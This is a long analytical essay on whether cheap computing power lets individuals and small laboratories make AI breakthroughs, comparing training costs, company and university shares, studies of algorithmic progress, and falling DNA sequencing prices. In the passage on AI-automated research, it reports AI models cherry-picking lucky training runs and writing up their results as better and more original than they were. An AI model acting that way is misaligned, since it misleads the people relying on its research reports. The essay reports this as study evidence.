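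Part of the disagreement is about who owns the hardware. V3 trained on 2,048 chips, which DeepSeek could use again for its next model. A newcomer buying that many H100s at the 2025 price of $26,000 each would have spent about $53 million, while V3's share of the chips' use cost about $6 million. The gap was even wider for GPT-4. Its hardware cost about $800 million to buy, according to Cottier and colleagues, and the final training run used up $40 million of its value.

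By DeepSeek's figures, someone who already has a strong base model can add a major ability for much less than the model cost to train. Anyone can download V3, the base model DeepSeek started from. But the $294,000 DeepSeek spent to add the ability is almost three times the largest individual budget, and OpenAI had shown the same ability four months earlier.

Older systems have the same hidden costs. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates that the final run of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go entirely by playing itself, cost about $3 million, or $3 million to $10 million with the experiments included. GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, but Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for its whole development cost $90 million. They also found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of four large models when company shares were counted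 as part of their pay.

The multiplier can be much higher for cheap models, as AlexNet's sixty or seventy runs show. No company could repeat GPT-4's training that often, so OpenAI's researchers had to experiment on smaller models first. The final-run costs in the table may therefore understate the total cost of cheap projects by a larger factor than that of expensive ones.

Even a multiplier of four would raise the cost of GPT-1 to about $13,000 and BERT to $28,000, pushing both over the $10,000 budget. AlphaFold 2 would cost $180,000, too much for any of the three budgets. Of the eight first showings since 2016, none would then fit the $10,000 budget and only two would fit the $100,000 budget.

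### Why the largest runs left individuals behind

Until about 2010, the training compute of milestone models grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Sevilla and colleagues find that training compute then began doubling about every six months, or growing 4.3-fold a year. They also identify a separate group of very large company models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models from the same time.

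Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of this growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally. Chip price-performance rose about 1.4-fold a year over the same period, so developers must have roughly tripled their spending on chip time each year.

Spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in training compute in more recent figures. The cost of the final training run for the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to Cottier and colleagues, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both rates describe the same models, higher spending explains a little over half of the growth, and cheaper computing explains the rest, including chips that run faster with lower-precision numbers. Because the two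 series cover different years and models, the evidence can only narrow the share due to spending to roughly one-half to three-quarters.

Money alone would not have been enough to train much larger systems in 2012. According to OpenAI, software for training on many GPUs was uncommon until 2014, so most results used between one and eight. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, but splitting the work further brought diminishing returns. Researchers then found ways to use more GPUs, for example by processing far more examples at each step. Epoch AI's list includes a Google project that used 800 GPUs in 2016 and xAI's Grok 4, which used 200,000 chips in 2025.

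A wealthy laboratory in 2013 could hire more people and run more experiments than a student, but it had trouble putting much more computing into a single network. This may be the main reason AlexNet and its successors fit the cheap-access explanation so well. Once wealthy laboratories could put more computing into each network, they moved ahead, even though chips kept getting cheaper for everyone. A budget of $10,000 would have bought AlexNet's machine several times over, but in 2023 it would have paid for only about one four-thousandth of GPT-4's final training run.

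The date of the change is less certain than its direction. Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the large-model group by judgement, justified the choice afterwards, and say the data allow other interpretations. Some early estimates have also changed a lot. *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* by Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP, but the newer figure in Epoch's notable list is 6.5 × 10^20, more than 150 times lower. On the lower figure, the final run would have cost a little over $100,000 at 2017 rental prices, far less than Carey's $3 million. The large models of the late 2010s would then look less like a separate group, but GPT-3 and its successors would be just as unaffordable.

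Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 that the largest publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Training Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of, would have cost about $800 million at October 2025 rental prices for H100 chips, although xAI used its own chips and probably paid less.

### Companies and universities

University laboratories made about 65% of the largest models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The largest models here are the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers produced about 81% of these models.

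Companies also came to dominate the wider list, which includes small models. They made nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, according to Allen and Taufer, and Epoch AI had then identified none from academia. The version of Epoch AI's list that runs to September 2025 has at least two from 2024, Cambrian-1 from New York University and RDT-1B from Tsinghua University, so the number was small but not zero. Of the 49 notable models it lists for 2025, companies made 44 alone, or about 90%, and another four with universities.

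Some evidence suggests that universities could no longer afford to compete, though these shares alone don't prove it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, among papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, teams with company researchers reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams. The share of papers written by universities alone also fell in research topics where papers mentioned computing more often.

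But companies had other advantages. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that academics study a wider range of questions, many of which need little computing. Companies also hired many academics, so some of the change came from researchers changing employers. And a model with a million monthly users counts as notable even if it introduced nothing new, which favours companies with products to sell.

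Free access to supercomputers did not bring academic teams up to companies' level of compute either. In Besiroglu and colleagues' data, the largest language-type model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences using supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It used less than 1% as much compute as the largest company model.

### Small models that beat larger ones

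Poker is the best counter-example among first demonstrations of a capability. In 2019 Pluribus became the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with hidden information, unlike chess and Go. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP, about a seventh of AlexNet's. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, 2019) puts the cost of computing Pluribus's basic strategy at about $144 in rented cloud time.

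This new ability appeared well after 2016 at a price almost anyone could afford. Brown worked at Facebook, but Sandholm was at Carnegie Mellon University, where the two had developed their methods over several years. A university group had also built DeepStack, which beat professionals at the two-player game in 2016. Epoch AI estimates that it used about as much compute as GPT-1. Poker has fixed rules, so a program can generate its own practice by playing itself, and better algorithms can greatly reduce the computation needed. The same is not true of writing or answering general questions, where a model has to learn from a vast amount of text.

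Pluribus also doesn't fit the cheap-access explanation neatly. Its computation would have been affordable long before 2019, so the delay came from the lack of a better algorithm, as the other-causes explanation predicts.

The Tiny Recursive Model is a more recent and more widely discussed case. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal designed it and was the only author of its paper, *Less is More* (2025). The model is a two-layer network with 7 million weights that repeatedly revises a draft answer. Training it took about three days on four H100s and cost roughly $500 at the time.

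Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI has two versions, and the second is harder.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% |
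| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The small network, which one researcher built with $500, beat models that cost millions, including DeepSeek-R1, on a test their makers cared about. It used at least 13,000 times less training compute than DeepSeek-R1. ARC Prize, which runs the test, later measured the network at 40% and 6.2% on puzzles it keeps private, so the result did not depend only on the public puzzles.

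But the comparison favours the Tiny Recursive Model. It learned from the example grids of the puzzles it was later tested on, with up to a thousand altered copies of each, and it needs new training before it can attempt a new set. The language models first saw each puzzle when they had to answer it. They could also write software or summarise a contract, which the Tiny Recursive Model cannot do.

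The small model did not hold the record even when it came out, since Grok 4 scored about twice as much on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. So the jump from under 20% to nearly 100% in about a year came from one of the best-funded companies. The small model showed that much of the computing in a large one is unnecessary for a single kind of puzzle, but it is weak evidence that individuals will be first to reach new general abilities.

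### Which explanation fits the first showings

Up to 2015, both lists support the cheap-access explanation, at least as a description of what the breakthroughs cost. Nearly every notable run was affordable, and several important ones came from universities or a start-up. For general abilities since about 2020, the lists support the largest-budget explanation.

GPT-3's training run would still have cost about $800,000 at October 2026 H100 rents, more than six years after OpenAI first did it. That is more than any individual budget in this test, so a fall in price to what an individual could afford cannot have triggered the jump. The same is true of GPT-4, by a much wider margin.

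"Largest budget" has to refer to the best-funded laboratories, though, because landmark systems did not always come from the largest training runs. DeepSeek-R1 used about a twelfth as much compute as the largest model of its time. If Claude Fable 5.2 resembles most of Anthropic's other models from 2026, it set its record with less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. These laboratories may have gained more from the number of experiments they could afford than from the size of the final run.

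For narrower abilities, the answer depends on which list is used. A list of games, protein models and weather forecasts would contain many cheap runs from every year, whose results often came from a new algorithm or an existing dataset, while a list of products that people use would contain almost none after 2020. Epoch AI's list includes both kinds and has shifted towards products, so part of the fall from 91% to zero reflects a change in what counts as notable. That change cannot explain the presence of GPT-3, GPT-4 or o1, which any reasonable list of new abilities would include.

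## Whether small budgets produce the methods that large systems use

No individual could have paid to train GPT-3 or GPT-4, but the companies that trained them relied on methods that other people had invented, sometimes on a single machine. A weaker form of the cheap-access explanation may therefore still be right. Individuals and small laboratories could be finding the methods through experiments they can afford, while large companies apply those methods at a scale nobody else can reach.

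### Why cheaper hardware might lead to better algorithms

Hanson suggested a mechanism for this in 2013, fifteen years after his debate with Moravec. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he started from a coincidence. Hardware and algorithms had improved at similar rates on several kinds of problem, although very different people produce them. Huge companies develop chips in tightly coordinated projects, while many small groups invent algorithms, mostly by watching and copying one another. He quoted these examples:

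| Problem | Period | Speedup from hardware | Speedup from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 years | 1,000× | 43,000× |
| Large sparse systems of equations | 25 years | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Motion of many bodies under gravity | 30 years | 10 million× | 10 billion× |

Algorithms improved faster than hardware in all three cases, but only about one and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Hanson quoted Katja Grace's estimates that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess and Go programs.

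Hanson thought the explanation that best fit what he had heard about algorithm design was that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but cannot explore most of them on slow computers. Faster hardware lets them try more ideas, and some of those beat the best existing method. If so, he argued, subsidising hardware research makes more sense than subsidising algorithm research, because better algorithms will follow anyway, a little later.

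He soon added that people may already know a better algorithm that is useless on small computers because its overhead is worthwhile only on large problems. Cheap computers help if progress comes from trying many ideas, since more people can experiment. But if a good algorithm already exists and needs a bigger computer, the first person to benefit will probably be someone who can afford that computer early.

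In deep learning, backpropagation was known for decades before hardware was fast enough for it. ReLU, the activation function in AlexNet, looks more like a product of trial and error. Researchers had believed that activation functions needed to be smooth, and ReLU's advantage is still hard to explain in theory.

Hanson's theory also predicts that algorithms that run in parallel would keep improving while progress on others slowed, because single processors had almost stopped getting faster by 2013 but parallel hardware was still improving. The success of neural networks on GPUs fits this prediction, but plenty of other theories would have predicted it too. The examples may also be unrepresentative, because people rarely measure algorithmic progress on problems where it has stopped. A similar table for sorting or file compression would probably show much less progress.

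### What chess programs gained from each

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because anyone can run an old program on a new computer. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Stockfish 8, from about twenty years later, was one of the last strong programs to evaluate positions without a neural network. A team with software like Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute than Fritz did. If the team had instead run Fritz on modern hardware, it could have won with well over 1,000 times less money.

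By that measure, hardware contributed much more than software. But if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software contributed far more. A chess program gains less from each doubling of its computing power as that power grows, so no realistic computer would have let Fritz catch up with Stockfish 8. Both results are correct, but they apply to different standards of play.

The comparison does not rule out Hanson's mechanism, because it counts only the computing that a program uses during a game. Programmers also need computers to test each change they make. Some of the fiftyfold gain from software may therefore have depended on cheaper hardware.

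### Thirty-six methods from two language models

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked at how much compute it took to invent such methods. The paper catalogues 36 methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-documented language models that were among the best downloadable models when they came out.

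For each method, Barnett added up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it, as with the Transformer. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the inventors' hardware, because some methods need many chips for a short time. For example, a better way of splitting a model across a cluster may leave the arithmetic unchanged, so its inventors only have to show that the cluster runs faster. That takes many GPUs but no full training run. Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of operations.

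Among the remaining methods, the compute used to develop a method grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Since computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, the cost of developing a typical method roughly doubled each year.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a compute cap. About half used less compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half fit within the hardware capacity of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

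These limits are high for an individual, though. Buying eight H100s would have cost about $208,000 in 2025, twice the largest test budget, although renting them for a month at October 2026 prices would cost about $16,000. The catalogue also lacks hardware figures for 13 of the methods. Nine of those used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the share that would fit comfortably on eight H100s is probably below half.

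The test budgets are more direct evidence. The table below shows what the test compute cost for the 27 methods where the amount can be measured, at rates from around the time of publication. These are the rates used earlier for gaming cards, the Transformer, BERT, GPT-3 and rented A100s.

| Published | Methods | Cost under $10,000 | Cost under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
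| 2022–2024 | 17 | 3 | 7 |

Most of the older methods cost less than $10,000, but only three of the newer ones did. One of those three, a way to spread long texts across many chips, needed about fifty times the hardware capacity of eight H100s. A small laboratory could have paid for the computation but would have struggled to get enough machines.

Universities invented five of the nine methods that cost under $10,000, but only one of the 18 that cost more. This is probably the best evidence for the weaker claim. Academic groups supplied methods for models they could not have trained themselves, mostly when the experiments were cheap.

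Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained with AdamW, an optimiser, which is the part of a training program that sets how much each weight changes. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced AdamW in Germany in 2017, with experiments that took about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP and would have cost around $3,000 in rented compute. Training DeepSeek-R1, including its V3 base model, took about 230,000 times as many operations as those experiments.

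Byte-pair encoding, which both models also use, breaks text into fragments that a network can process. Researchers at a British university adapted it for translation in 2015, using about as much computing as one gaming card could do in two months.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett's estimates are lower bounds because they exclude failed attempts and the earlier research behind each idea. If the true totals were four times as high, AdamW would have cost about $12,000 and the Transformer $28,000. Barnett also points out that researchers could have spent less, for example by stopping unpromising runs sooner, so each method could perhaps have been invented for less than its recorded cost.

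The catalogue's omission of later validation matters more for the weaker claim. A paper may show that a method works on a small model, but a company about to spend millions of dollars needs evidence that it will work on a large one. Other groups often provide that evidence in separate papers, which the catalogue usually excludes. If small laboratories invent methods that only large ones can confirm, cheap experiments are essential but not enough to produce the methods that large systems use.

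The choice of models also makes recent methods look more expensive, because developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and four of those five cost more than $100,000. Without those five, three of the 12 remaining methods from 2022 to 2024 cost under $10,000, which is still a much smaller share than before 2022.

The catalogue doesn't include methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, or methods for the later stage of training, in which models learn to reason. If the trend in the catalogue continued to 2028, developing a typical method would take 10^24 FLOP and cost about $2.6 million at October 2026 rents.

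### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

A method can be invented on a small budget and still be of little use to people who train small models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT examined this problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a language model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The MIT group tried to find out which methods were responsible.

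In one experiment, researchers replaced the components of a small modern language model with older ones, one at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to efficiency. All the modern components together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

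The group then measured how the factor by which a new method reduced the compute needed to match the old one changed as models grew. For most components, this factor stayed about the same, but for the Transformer it increased. In the group's experiments, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

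Gundlach and colleagues projected these trends to a training run of about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, even an early Transformer would need 352 times less compute than an LSTM. Balancing model size and the amount of training text better adds a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements they included add a factor of 2.6. Together, these factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier study's estimate. But at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware.

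These projections extend far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million weights. A small error in how quickly the LSTM improves with scale would change the total considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning to train Transformers well at large sizes and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, which could exaggerate the gap.

Better data might account for some of the missing progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be improvements in data quality. If so, catalogues of network designs and optimisers could miss much of that progress. Barnett's list includes only four methods for preparing data or text, and their costs range from almost nothing to about $740,000.

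Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a laboratory trains larger and larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each input uses only part of the network. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's benefit increases with scale, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold. A comparison with LSTMs could therefore show rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody invented anything new.

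*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago group that reached a similar conclusion by dividing methods into two kinds. Compute-independent methods help models of any size, while compute-dependent methods help little, or even do harm, until models are large. On a language model with 165 million weights, three compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The group estimated that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

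Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. That figure is less independent than it looks, because the group classified methods partly by whether they appeared only in the largest models, and nearly all the compute-dependent advances it found were the Transformer or derived from it. Still, in both studies one design produced most of the measured gain.

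### How a cheap method can need an expensive test

The two sets of findings are compatible because Barnett estimates what people spent inventing a method, while Gundlach and Josephson estimate how much the method saves others who use it. Three methods show how little these amounts are related.

| Method | Cost of the published experiments | Gain as training runs grew |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, a way to keep signals inside a network at a steady size | $3,400 | Less than twofold in small tests, with no sign of growth |
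| Transformer | $7,000 | Large in small tests, and much larger at scale |
| Chinchilla, a rule for balancing model size and data | $620,000 | Close to none in small runs, 3.7-fold at 2023 scale |

The Transformer was cheap to develop, although most of its benefit came later, in much larger models. Its inventors could tell from experiments on a single machine that it worked, because the gain was already substantial at that size. A small budget can therefore produce a method whose benefit grows with scale, provided that some of the benefit appears in small models.

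The Chinchilla scaling rule would have been harder to establish on a small budget. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between larger models and more text. In 2022, the team that trained Chinchilla found that this rule used too little text and proposed a new one. The two rules gave similar results in the range Kaplan's team had tested and diverged only in larger runs. Exposing the mistake took about 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's training compute. Someone with $10,000 might have guessed the right answer but would have struggled to prove it.

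Cheap experiments may also lead researchers to discard good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A small laboratory would reject such a method after its first test, so it would never appear in a catalogue of successful inventions made on small budgets, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Sometimes an idea becomes useful only when models are larger. One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a Transformer needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on models too small for memory to be a serious problem, and saw little benefit. It became valuable as models grew, and developers later used it in large language models such as PaLM and Falcon. This fits Hanson's idea that some algorithms need bigger computers before they are useful, and in this case the people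 who benefited were those who had such computers.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. As evidence, he points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though only a few projects can afford the largest training runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Running a hundred H100s for a month would cost about $200,000 at October 2026 prices. If Josephson is right, the leading companies do not need to test every idea at full scale, but even their small experiments cost far more than an individual can afford.

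Davidson argues in a later article, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), that the problem is small when a company measures its progress every year or so. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10^25. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. At the previous year's scale, they might be 2.5 times as efficient, which is only slightly worse.

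That reasoning works for a company whose training runs triple in size in a year. An individual may have a millionth of the frontier's compute, and the difference in benefit over that range could be very large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly illustrates the difference, using projections to 2025 that are higher than the MIT group's revised totals. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing, compared with about every 13 months for someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

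Even the slower rate is almost a doubling each year, which is faster than computing prices usually fall. People with small budgets have therefore gained a good deal from better algorithms, but they have fallen further behind the companies that gained more.

### Methods inside the leading laboratories

Better methods now seem to matter more than larger training runs, at least at Anthropic. In December 2026 Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company later clarified that Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. A commenter on that post points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models may have used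 more.

Kaplan's account does not mean that small budgets supplied the better methods. Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which makes sense if Anthropic finds its methods by running many experiments. Anthropic does not publish most of those methods, so outsiders cannot tell how many began in low-budget academic research.

The most direct recent test of what researchers can discover on a modest budget used AI systems as the researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new technique for the later stage of training. That much computing would cost about $8,200 at October 2026 rental prices for an H100, so each project would fit a $10,000 budget. The models had no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the models' results with those of Self-Distillation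 Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and neither model had seen it.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of it by a generous count, but its method made training much slower. At equal training times, the part of the method that followed the rules reached only 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked out lucky scores, and their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were.

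Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO during training but still failed to match it, because they had trouble carrying it out. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but stopped after several bad experiments.

A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), used broader questions. AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days to work on them and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

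These tests count against the idea that a modest amount of compute is enough to produce a new method. The agents had the compute and could write the code, but they lacked something the human researchers had, probably a better sense of which experiments to run and how to interpret them. The evidence is limited, since the two studies cover only three research problems and neither gave human researchers the same budget. A larger budget might have helped the agents, or it might have given them more chances to select scores that were high by luck.

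Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. If this improvement continues, an individual with $10,000 may eventually be able to run many research projects that they lack the skill to carry out alone. Large companies could run thousands of times as many and test the best ideas on models that no individual could afford to train.

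## What followed when DNA sequencing became cheap

DNA sequencing offers a separate test of the cheap-access explanation, because its price fell much faster than the price of computing. Sequencing means finding the order of the four chemical units, called bases, along a strand of DNA. An organism's genome is all of its DNA, which in humans is about three billion bases long. Machines cannot read a whole genome in one piece, so researchers break the DNA into pieces, read each one, and use a computer to work out how they fit together. They read each base several times to catch errors, and the average number of readings per base is called the coverage.

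### The cost of a genome since 2001

From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) recorded what sequencing cost at the large centres it funded. Wetterstrand and LoTempio (2026), in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain that its well-known cost per genome is a calculation. Until 2009 the centres mostly sequenced other things, such as the chicken and the chimpanzee, and NHGRI worked out what a human genome would have cost at the same rate:

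cost per genome = 3,000 × coverage × cost per million bases.

In September 2001, a million bases cost $5,292 and the machines of the time needed sixfold coverage, which gives $95 million.

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $343,000 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 |
| April 2015 | $4,200 |
| July 2015 | $1,400 |
| February 2019 | $989 |
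| May 2022 | $525 |

The cost of sequencing began to fall much faster when the centres moved to a new generation of machines, which read huge numbers of short pieces of DNA at once. In the four years from October 2007 it fell about 920-fold, halving every five months. Computing that doubled in power every two years would have become four times cheaper over the same period. A single new machine could also do work that had occupied several people, according to *Will long-read sequencing technologies replace short-read sequencing technologies*, a 2020 review.

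The cost then barely halved between late 2011 and early 2015, before Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, released a much faster system. Illumina says in *Now that NGS is more affordable, how can we make it easier?* (2025) that the industry reached its long-standing target of a $1,000 genome in 2015, but NHGRI's figure first fell below $1,000 in February 2019.

The two may cover different costs. NHGRI's *DNA Sequencing Costs* (2023) includes wages, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the cost of machines spread over three years. It leaves out quality checks, the development of better methods, and most of the analysis, including finding and interpreting differences between people.

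NHGRI's record stops in May 2022, and newer figures come mostly from companies that sell the machines. Illumina put the price of sequencing a genome at about $200 in August 2025. In February 2026 Element Biosciences announced a machine that can do it for $100, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune (2026), and in October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome. PacBio (2025), whose machines read much longer pieces of DNA, promised large customers a price below $300.

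Patients pay far more than these prices suggest. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*, a 2025 review, reports that headline prices usually omit sample preparation, data storage and interpretation, and cites an estimate of $3,400 for a clinical test with all costs included. But Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade genome sequencing to the public for $599 in August.

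The cheapest genomes also require expensive machines. Ultima Genomics sells one for $850,000 that can sequence 30,000 human genomes a year. At full use over three years, the machine adds about $9 to the cost of each genome, but a laboratory that sequenced only 100 a year would pay about $2,800 per genome for the machine alone. *Challenges of Identifying Clinically Actionable Genetic Variants for Precision Medicine*, a 2016 review, lists prices of $500,000 to $900,000 for the large machines of the time. So genomes have become cheap, but small laboratories still can't afford the machines. Most researchers instead pay someone else to run the machine, much as AI researchers rent GPUs. The University of Minnesota's genomics centre, UMGC, for example, sells genome sequencing on an Ultima machine.

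### When one laboratory could afford it

The test budgets used for AI also suit a single biology laboratory. The table shows when each budget was first enough to sequence one human genome, and one bacterial genome of five million bases, at NHGRI's recorded costs.

| Budget | One human genome | One bacterial genome |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | October 2009 | March 2003 |
| $10,000 | October 2011 | January 2008 |
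| $1,000 | February 2019 | October 2008 |

Converting the costs to 2025 dollars delays these dates by at most ten months. A larger problem is that NHGRI measured costs at a few very large centres, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that, until recently, only operations of that size could achieve those costs. A small laboratory buying sequencing from a company might have paid more or less.

Most studies need more than one genome, so the price at which a study becomes affordable depends on how much sequencing it requires. With $100,000, a laboratory could sequence ten people in October 2011 and a hundred in February 2019. Some questions need very little sequencing. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 bases, and sequencing it would have cost less than $1,000 at NHGRI's 2001 rate.

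### Who made the main advances

The costs in the last column come from NHGRI's record, except for the first, which is the estimated cost of the draft itself.

| Advance | Date | Who did it | Cost of a human genome then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of the human genome | 2000 | Large centres in several countries | $300 million |
| Common variants linked to an eye disease | 2005 | Four separate research teams | $16 million |
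| Whole genome of one patient's cancer | 2008 | A large centre at Washington University in St. Louis | $343,000 |
| Active genes of a single cell, read by sequencing | 2009 | A Cambridge laboratory with a machine manufacturer | $155,000 |
| Gene for a rare disease, found by sequencing patients | 2010 | Laboratories at the University of Washington | $47,000 |
| Draft of the Neanderthal genome | 2010 | A large project led from the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig | $32,000 |
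| First public genome of the COVID-19 virus | 2020 | A group at Fudan University in Shanghai | $645 |

The Human Genome Project fits the explanation that advances come from the largest budgets. NHGRI estimates that producing the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion, including the work needed to finish the draft. The American programme, which also paid for new technology and the genomes of other species, cost about $2.7 billion. No small laboratory could have produced the sequence, and nearly all later work with human DNA used it.

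The 2005 studies of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old people, were much cheaper. *The Impact of the Human Genome Project on Complex Disease*, a 2014 review, says that researchers already knew the immune system contributed to the disease, but this knowledge had not led them to a confirmed gene. A genome-wide association study checks hundreds of thousands of places in the genome for variants that are more common in patients than in other people. Researchers read those places with a genotyping chip, which tests only for known variants.

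The first genome-wide association study of age-related macular degeneration compared 96 patients with 50 people without the disease. Sequencing all 146 would have cost about $2.4 billion at the time. *Age-related macular degeneration*, a 2015 review, reports that four separate studies in 2005 found variants in the same gene, *CFH*. The cheap-access explanation predicts this kind of near-simultaneous discovery. But the relevant price was that of a genotyping chip, not sequencing, and earlier family studies had already pointed towards the right chromosome.

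The rare-disease result best fits the cheap-access explanation. The researchers sequenced only the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, which cost about a third as much as sequencing the whole genome. In October 2009, a few months before the paper appeared, sequencing the exomes of the study's four patients would have cost about $94,000. However, the researchers were specialists in sequencing, and the method worked partly because each of these diseases is caused by a single variant with a very strong effect.

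The single-cell study also needed much less sequencing than a human genome. Reading a Neanderthal genome took more sequencing than the table suggests, because most of the DNA in old bones comes from microbes. The threshold explains almost nothing about pathogen tracking, since sequencing a virus genome had been affordable for nearly twenty years by 2020. The urgency of a pandemic, faster machines and public databases better explain the millions of virus genomes that followed.

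None of the smaller groups in the table depended on a cheap whole human genome. They found questions they could answer with less sequencing, while well-funded centres did the projects that needed most of a large genome. Six of the seven advances had already happened by October 2011, when a human genome first cost less than $10,000.

Four of the seven advances came between 2008 and 2010, as the cost of a genome fell about a hundredfold. This is some evidence that the new machines triggered them. But genomics has no contest like ImageNet, so nobody can say how many years of earlier progress each one represents. The list also contains only successes, chosen because they are well known.

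### Matching prices to scientific questions

*Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, 2026), a University of Minnesota Press chapter by two NHGRI employees, gives a more detailed account. It sets NHGRI's cost record and the growth in sequencing output alongside the main projects of the period. For each kind of project, it records the price at which the work became practical, the years of fastest progress, and the questions the work let researchers ask.

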